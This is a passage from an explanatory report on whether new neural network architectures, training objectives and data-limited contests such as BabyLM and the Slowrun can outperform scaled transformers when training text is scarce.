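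In that situation the lesson is an argument for data efficiency. Suppose the usable text stays at 300 trillion tokens while training compute grows fourfold a year. Compute per token then also grows fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years. A general method that could turn this extra compute into better learning would use computation as Sutton recommends. Simply training on the same text again does not work for long, because repeats soon lose their value. The fixed supply would also favour a structured model, because the flexible model might never get enough data to reach the crossover point.

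Every learner needs some assumptions, so a very efficient one must have assumptions that fit the world well. The lesson concerns where those assumptions come from, and it allows even the ones a child inherits, because evolution found them by search and nobody designed them. Researchers could in principle search for architectures in the same way. The Evolved Transformer came from such a search on translation models, but its slight advantage over the standard transformer disappeared as the models grew. A search at small scale can therefore pick a design that loses its advantage in larger models, while searching at large scale requires many large training runs.

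## New architectures tested against scaled transformers

A new architecture can lose its lead over the standard transformer as it grows, as the Evolved Transformer did, so it has to beat the transformer at several sizes before anyone can judge how it would perform at the frontier.

### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison between a new architecture and a transformer meets four conditions.

1. Both designs train on the same text with the same compute. Researchers should count chip-hours as well as operations, because some designs make poor use of the chips.
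2. Researchers tune both with equal effort, including the optimiser, the learning rate and the model size.
3. They train each design at three or more sizes. A power law fits any two points exactly, so two sizes cannot reveal a bend.
4. They fit a scaling exponent to each design and estimate its uncertainty.

Small measurement errors grow when researchers extrapolate. Suppose the test runs span a hundredfold range of compute, and each measurement of the reducible loss is accurate to within 5 per cent. The fitted exponent could then be off by about 0.02. After another thousandfold increase in compute, the predicted reducible loss would be off by about 16 per cent, equivalent to a 2.3-fold difference in compute under the corrected Chinchilla constants.

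Unequal tuning can bias comparisons with transformers in either direction. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists conditions a system must meet before it scales regularly, including a stable optimiser, a careful training schedule and good infrastructure. A promising design can fail because nobody has found the right optimiser for it. More often, researchers tune their own design for months and run the transformer with default settings.

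### Designs that remove an obstacle to scaling

Some new designs remove an obstacle that keeps a network from using more compute, while others change what it learns from each example. The researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) that architecture research mainly removes such obstacles, and that a lower loss at a given size is often a by-product. Patel and Han cite this argument to explain why their experiment, in which they attributed a 3.7-fold gain to models and a 12-fold gain to data, understates the importance of work on models.

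Millidge's classic example is attention. A recurrent network compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size summary, and the training signal fades as it travels back through long passages, so the network learns little from distant words. Attention removes both obstacles. The 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues fits this account, since recurrent networks matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

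Depth causes a similar problem. If each of 100 layers multiplied a signal by 0.9, about 1/38,000 of it would survive, and if each multiplied it by 1.1, it would grow about 14,000-fold. Residual connections instead add each layer's output to a running total, which makes much deeper networks trainable.

Mixture-of-experts removes a limit on how much a model can store, because a small router picks a few sub-networks for each token and the rest stay idle. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, which takes 18 times less arithmetic than using them all. Millidge estimates that the largest models that use every parameter for each token have hundreds of billions of parameters, and that the largest mixture-of-experts models have around 10 trillion.

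Several changes to attention deal with long inputs. Attention stores keys and values for every earlier token, then compares each new token with the keys and reads from the values. Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. By calculation, this sharing reduces the memory needed to store them for a 128,000-token conversation from 336 gigabytes to 42.

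Sparse attention goes further by attending to only some of the earlier tokens. In DeepSeek's version, a small attention block that uses little compute scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 most relevant, about 1/62 of a 128,000-token input. The small block still compares every token with every earlier one, so compute still grows with the square of the input length, but from a much lower starting point. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it introduced this method in 2025, though that is only indirect evidence of how much compute it saves.

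State-space layers and the related linear attention return to a summary of fixed size, but compute it in a way that chips can run in parallel. *When Architecture Becomes Infrastructure* describes the hopes in 2023 and 2024 that such designs, including Mamba, RWKV and RetNet, would replace the transformer, but none did. A fixed-size summary cannot hold all of an ever-longer text, so developers mix these layers with ordinary attention.

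One such hybrid, Kimi Linear (2025) from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, comes close to meeting the conditions for a fair test. It uses linear attention in three of every four attention layers. Moonshot trained hybrids and full-attention models of five sizes with the same recipe, and the fitted curves showed that full attention needed about 1.2 times the compute to match the hybrid. The hybrid also cut the stored record by up to 75 per cent and wrote text up to six times as fast with inputs of a million tokens. But MiniMax, another Chinese developer, returned to full attention in 2025 after using a hybrid in an earlier model. It said that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning had appeared only at larger scale.

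Other changes keep large runs stable. Attention scores can grow during training until small differences between them cause numerical instability. Query-key normalisation prevents this by rescaling the numbers used to compute the scores. According to Millidge, it barely affects the loss of small models but is vital for large ones. He suspects that most obstacles likewise start as slight inefficiencies and compound with scale. His essay reports no measurements of its own, but the measured savings above fit his interpretation.

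The best design also depends on the hardware. Nvidia's chips are limited more by how fast they can move data than by how much they can store, which favours mixture-of-experts. Millidge notes that the reverse is essentially true of chips from Groq and Cerebras, which rely on fast on-chip memory.

None of these designs reduces the amount of text a model needs, and they can make a shortage arrive sooner. Making a design eight times as efficient has the same effect as having eight times as much compute, and under the Chinchilla rule a developer would then need 2.8 times as much text.

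### Small networks that repeat a computation

Running a small network many times is one way to try to learn more from each example. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the start-up Sapient Intelligence published in 2025, has 27 million parameters in two modules, one of which updates more often than the other. It drafts an answer to a puzzle, then repeatedly feeds its working back in and revises the answer. Sapient trained it on about a thousand ARC-AGI puzzles and many altered copies with swapped colours or rotated grids. When ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles, it scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

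ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The hierarchy that gave the model its name contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well as the two modules. Much of the performance came from the repeated revision, especially during training, and from the altered copies of the puzzles.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung reduced HRM's design to a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (2025). It scored 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and about 6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, better than HRM. Doubling the layers and halving the repetition lowered its score on hard Sudoku puzzles from 87 per cent to about 80 per cent, so a larger network did not help. Both models have to train on a puzzle's example grids before they can attempt it. Their results are evidence that repetition helps a small network learn a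 narrow task from little data, but don't show whether the same is true of language.

The usual ways to give a transformer more compute, such as making it wider or deeper, also add parameters, which can overfit when text is scarce. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) saw this in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, where they trained standard transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 million to 100 million words. Larger models always fitted the training text better, but with the least text their test scores levelled off or fell.

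Their alternative, RecursiveGPT, applies one transformer layer up to 24 times, which adds compute with hardly any new parameters. It also stores its vocabulary in a compressed form, because vocabulary tables take up a large share of a small model's parameters. In one of the standard models below, which has 32,768 tokens and 384 numbers for each, the input and output tables together take 25 million of the 41 million parameters.

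| Training words | Model | Parameters | Average score on three language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Standard | 41 million | 44.93 |
| 10 million | Standard, compressed vocabulary | 29 million | 45.07 |
| 10 million | Recursive, 16 repetitions | 28 million | 45.80 |
| 100 million | Standard | 1,220 million | 63.47 |
| 100 million | Recursive, 24 repetitions | 124 million | 61.92 |
| 100 million | Recursive, 24 repetitions | 404 million | 63.93 |

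The recursive models score higher than the standard ones, by 0.7 points at 10 million words of training text and 0.5 at 100 million. The comparison is better than most, because Gülbahar and colleagues searched for the best size of standard model and averaged over three random starting points. They also trained standard models for more passes to match the recursive models' compute, which made the standard models worse. However, they did not retune the settings for every size, and they trained recursive models on only two amounts of text, too few to show a bend in the scaling curve. At 10 million words, the recursive models' scores rose up to 16 repetitions and then slipped, probably because a layer that runs many times is harder to train.

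*Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) uses a similar idea to save parameters. Its 12-million-parameter model scores 35.42 on a set of nine measures of language ability and human-likeness, while a GPT-2 model ten times its size scores 37.38. That would be a good tradeoff when memory is limited, but it does little to address a shortage of training text.

### Changing what the network predicts

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes sceptics who disagree about whether the problem is the architecture of language models or how developers train them. Two of the best-known alternatives, JEPA and diffusion, mainly change the training, and their large versions usually still use a transformer.

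A JEPA, the design that LeCun favours, has an encoder that turns each part of an input into a list of numbers, and a predictor that guesses the numbers for a hidden part from those for the visible part. Training penalises only the difference between the predicted numbers and the target numbers, which are the encoded version of the hidden part, so an encoder that gave every input the same numbers would make no errors and learn nothing. A common remedy is to take the target numbers from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

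The largest well-documented joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which has about a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of video. For language, the most careful comparison involves VL-JEPA (2025), a 1.6-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and video by predicting a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. It outperformed a token-predicting model that had the same vision encoder and training data, with half as many trainable parameters. But VL-JEPA's text encoder and predictor both started from existing language models, so the experiment did not test whether a JEPA can learn language without next-token training. It also needs a separate decoder to write out its answers.

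A next-token model makes the same predictions each time it trains on a document, but a diffusion language model restores a different random set of hidden tokens on each pass, so repeated text stays useful for longer. A 2025 comparison of the two under scarce data measured how quickly repeated text loses value, using a constant for which a higher number means slower decline. The constant was about 500 for diffusion and about 30 for next-token models. Diffusion performed better only when compute was plentiful.

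Comparisons at larger scale are less controlled. LLaDA (2025), a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and roughly matched Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion. That could mean diffusion training gains more from each token, but the two models were trained on different text, and developers' data had improved in the meantime. A later version with 100 billion parameters started from a model its developers had already trained to predict the next token, so its abilities don't show what diffusion training can achieve alone.

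### Networks that keep learning in use

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. In test-time training, the model keeps updating some of its parameters as it processes text, by predicting each token and learning from its errors. It can then store information from the text in those parameters instead of in a record that grows with the text.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) applied test-time training to transformers with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens. As inputs got longer, these models' loss improved as much as that of transformers with full attention, while Mamba-style models fell behind. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, the test-time training models ran 2.7 times as fast as those with full attention. They were slower to train on short passages, because training has to calculate how each starting parameter affects every later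 update.

This is mainly an efficient way to handle long inputs, and the model discards what it has learned after each one. A network that learned permanently from use would have to add new abilities without damaging old ones. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why that is hard to check. In its controlled tasks, models that had recovered their performance on familiar items could still fail to apply the same method to new ones.

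### Contests that fix the amount of text

Contests that give every entrant the same small amount of text test more directly how much a design learns from each example. The best established is BabyLM, which reached its fourth year in 2026. Its Strict track allows 100 million words and its Strict-Small track 10 million. Since 2025, entrants may make at most ten training passes over their text, because the organisers had seen that more passes gave an advantage to teams with more compute.

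Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that new training objectives and architectures did best in 2025, although the most popular approach was curriculum learning, which controls the order of the training text. The winners on language tasks in the two text-only tracks both changed the training objective.

| Track | Winner on language tasks | What it changed | Winner's score | Best GPT-BERT baseline | GPT-2 baseline |
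|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Simple-Diffusion | Restores hidden tokens, as a diffusion model | 58.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Chooses which tokens to hide by how hard they are to predict | 58.3 | 57.3 | 49.1 |

GPT-BERT, the winner of the previous year's contest, combines next-token prediction with filling in blanks. The organisers entered it as a baseline, and in the Strict track no submission beat it on language tasks. It scored 7 to 8 points higher than GPT-2, but the two models differ in attention, layers, objective and training settings, so the gap cannot be credited to architecture alone. In the Strict-Small track, a mixture-of-experts model won the human-likeness award, which rewards matching people's reading times and the order in which children learn words. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and score in either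 text-only track.

The competition was closer in 2026. Yang and colleagues compare ten entries from the public Strict-Small leaderboard of 8 September, a snapshot that was not used to decide the awards.

| Entry | Main change | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Qiushi Engine, second model | Training data and objective | 42.25 |
| Qiushi Engine, first model | Training data and continued training | 42.02 |
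| WWM curriculum | Training recipe, judging by its name | 41.80 |
| RecGPT-10M | Repeated layers | 41.53 |

All ten entries scored between 40.67 and 42.25, compared with 37.38 for the GPT-2 baseline in a July snapshot. The leading models come from Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University, which rewrote some of the text more compactly and used the saved words for further material. For the second model, Qiushi Engine hid more of the nearby words, so the model had to use information from further back. For example, if a passage says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, the model has to use that information instead of the usual link between keys and drawers. Yang and colleagues continued training from the same starting model twice with this method, and both times it beat ordinary continued training.

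Architectural changes produced some gains in 2026. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) changes the form of some attention heads, and its best model beat the GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine measures in the Strict track. But GPT-2 is a weak baseline, and the paper's models in the smaller track differ from it in optimiser and activation function as well as attention. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports on a competition with 18 teams and 28 models, in which variants of BERT, a transformer from 2018, won the prizes for language understanding and cognitive modelling.

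The Slowrun, a contest by Q Labs, gives entrants 100 million tokens of web text and sets no limit on compute, time or passes over the data. The lowest loss on unseen text wins. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks. The winning method combined the predictions of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, and matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Each of the ten models had 18 parameters per token of text, about 360 times the Chinchilla ratio.

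That tenfold figure depends on the baseline. *q0* (2026) explains that the contest looks up each result on a curve of losses from a standard training recipe, using the best of three model sizes at each amount of text. The curve is nearly flat at large amounts of text. Loss falls by only 0.08 between 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens, so an entry with a tenfold gain that lowered its loss by another 0.08 would have a fourteenfold gain. The standard recipe also was not designed for scarce text. Still, the contest shows that heavy use of compute can make up for a good deal of missing text without a new architecture, at least at this scale.

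Methods from contests to train a small model as fast as possible sometimes reach the frontier. METR (2026) notes that the Muon optimiser, which came out of one such contest, was later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models.

On the whole, objectives and recipes have won more than architectures, but the contests are poor guides to what would happen with trillions of tokens. On GlobalPIQA, one of the 2026 measures, random guessing would score 37.5 on average, and the ten entries that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 36 and 41. The 2025 organisers also found that the models could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. They cite research suggesting that the internal mechanisms for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than 100 million words provide. The contests therefore cannot detect whether an architecture would help with or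 fail at abilities that do not appear at this scale.

### Evidence that a new architecture is necessary

An architecture that reaches the same loss as a transformer with fewer chip-hours is cheaper to train, but a developer with a larger budget can use a transformer instead. A new architecture would be necessary only if a transformer could not match it with any affordable amount of compute.

When the supply of text is fixed, researchers could test whether more compute would let a transformer match a new architecture by training both on three or more amounts of text, each ten times the last. At each amount, they would give the transformer every known advantage, including larger models, repeated passes, strong regularisation, rewritten text and combinations of several models, until its loss stopped falling, then do the same for the new architecture. If the new architecture levelled off at a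 lower loss every time, and its lead grew with the amount of text, then compute could not close the gap.

Suppose again that two designs have the same data penalty at 1 trillion tokens, with a data exponent of 0.5 for the new design and 0.366, the corrected Chinchilla value, for the transformer. The transformer's penalty would then be 1.36 times as large as the new design's at 10 trillion tokens and 1.85 times as large at 100 trillion. To match the new design's penalty on the usable stock of 300 trillion tokens, a transformer would need about 2,400 trillion, or eight times as much text, which is most of what Epoch AI estimates the whole web contains.

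A transformer could also face an obstacle of the kind Millidge describes. Its loss would then depart from the power law even as text and compute kept growing, and careful tuning would not correct this. A new design would stay on the curve. Researchers would have to see this at several large sizes, because a single bad run can look the same. Results from commercial frontier models are unlikely to resolve the question, since their developers rarely publish the architecture.

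The recursive models of Gülbahar and colleagues come closest to the fixed-text test, because the standard models they were compared with had already passed their best size on the smaller amount of text. The recursive models' lead did not widen with more text. But a shortage of compute kept the larger recursive models well below the size the researchers expected to work best, and they have not yet tried a third amount of text.
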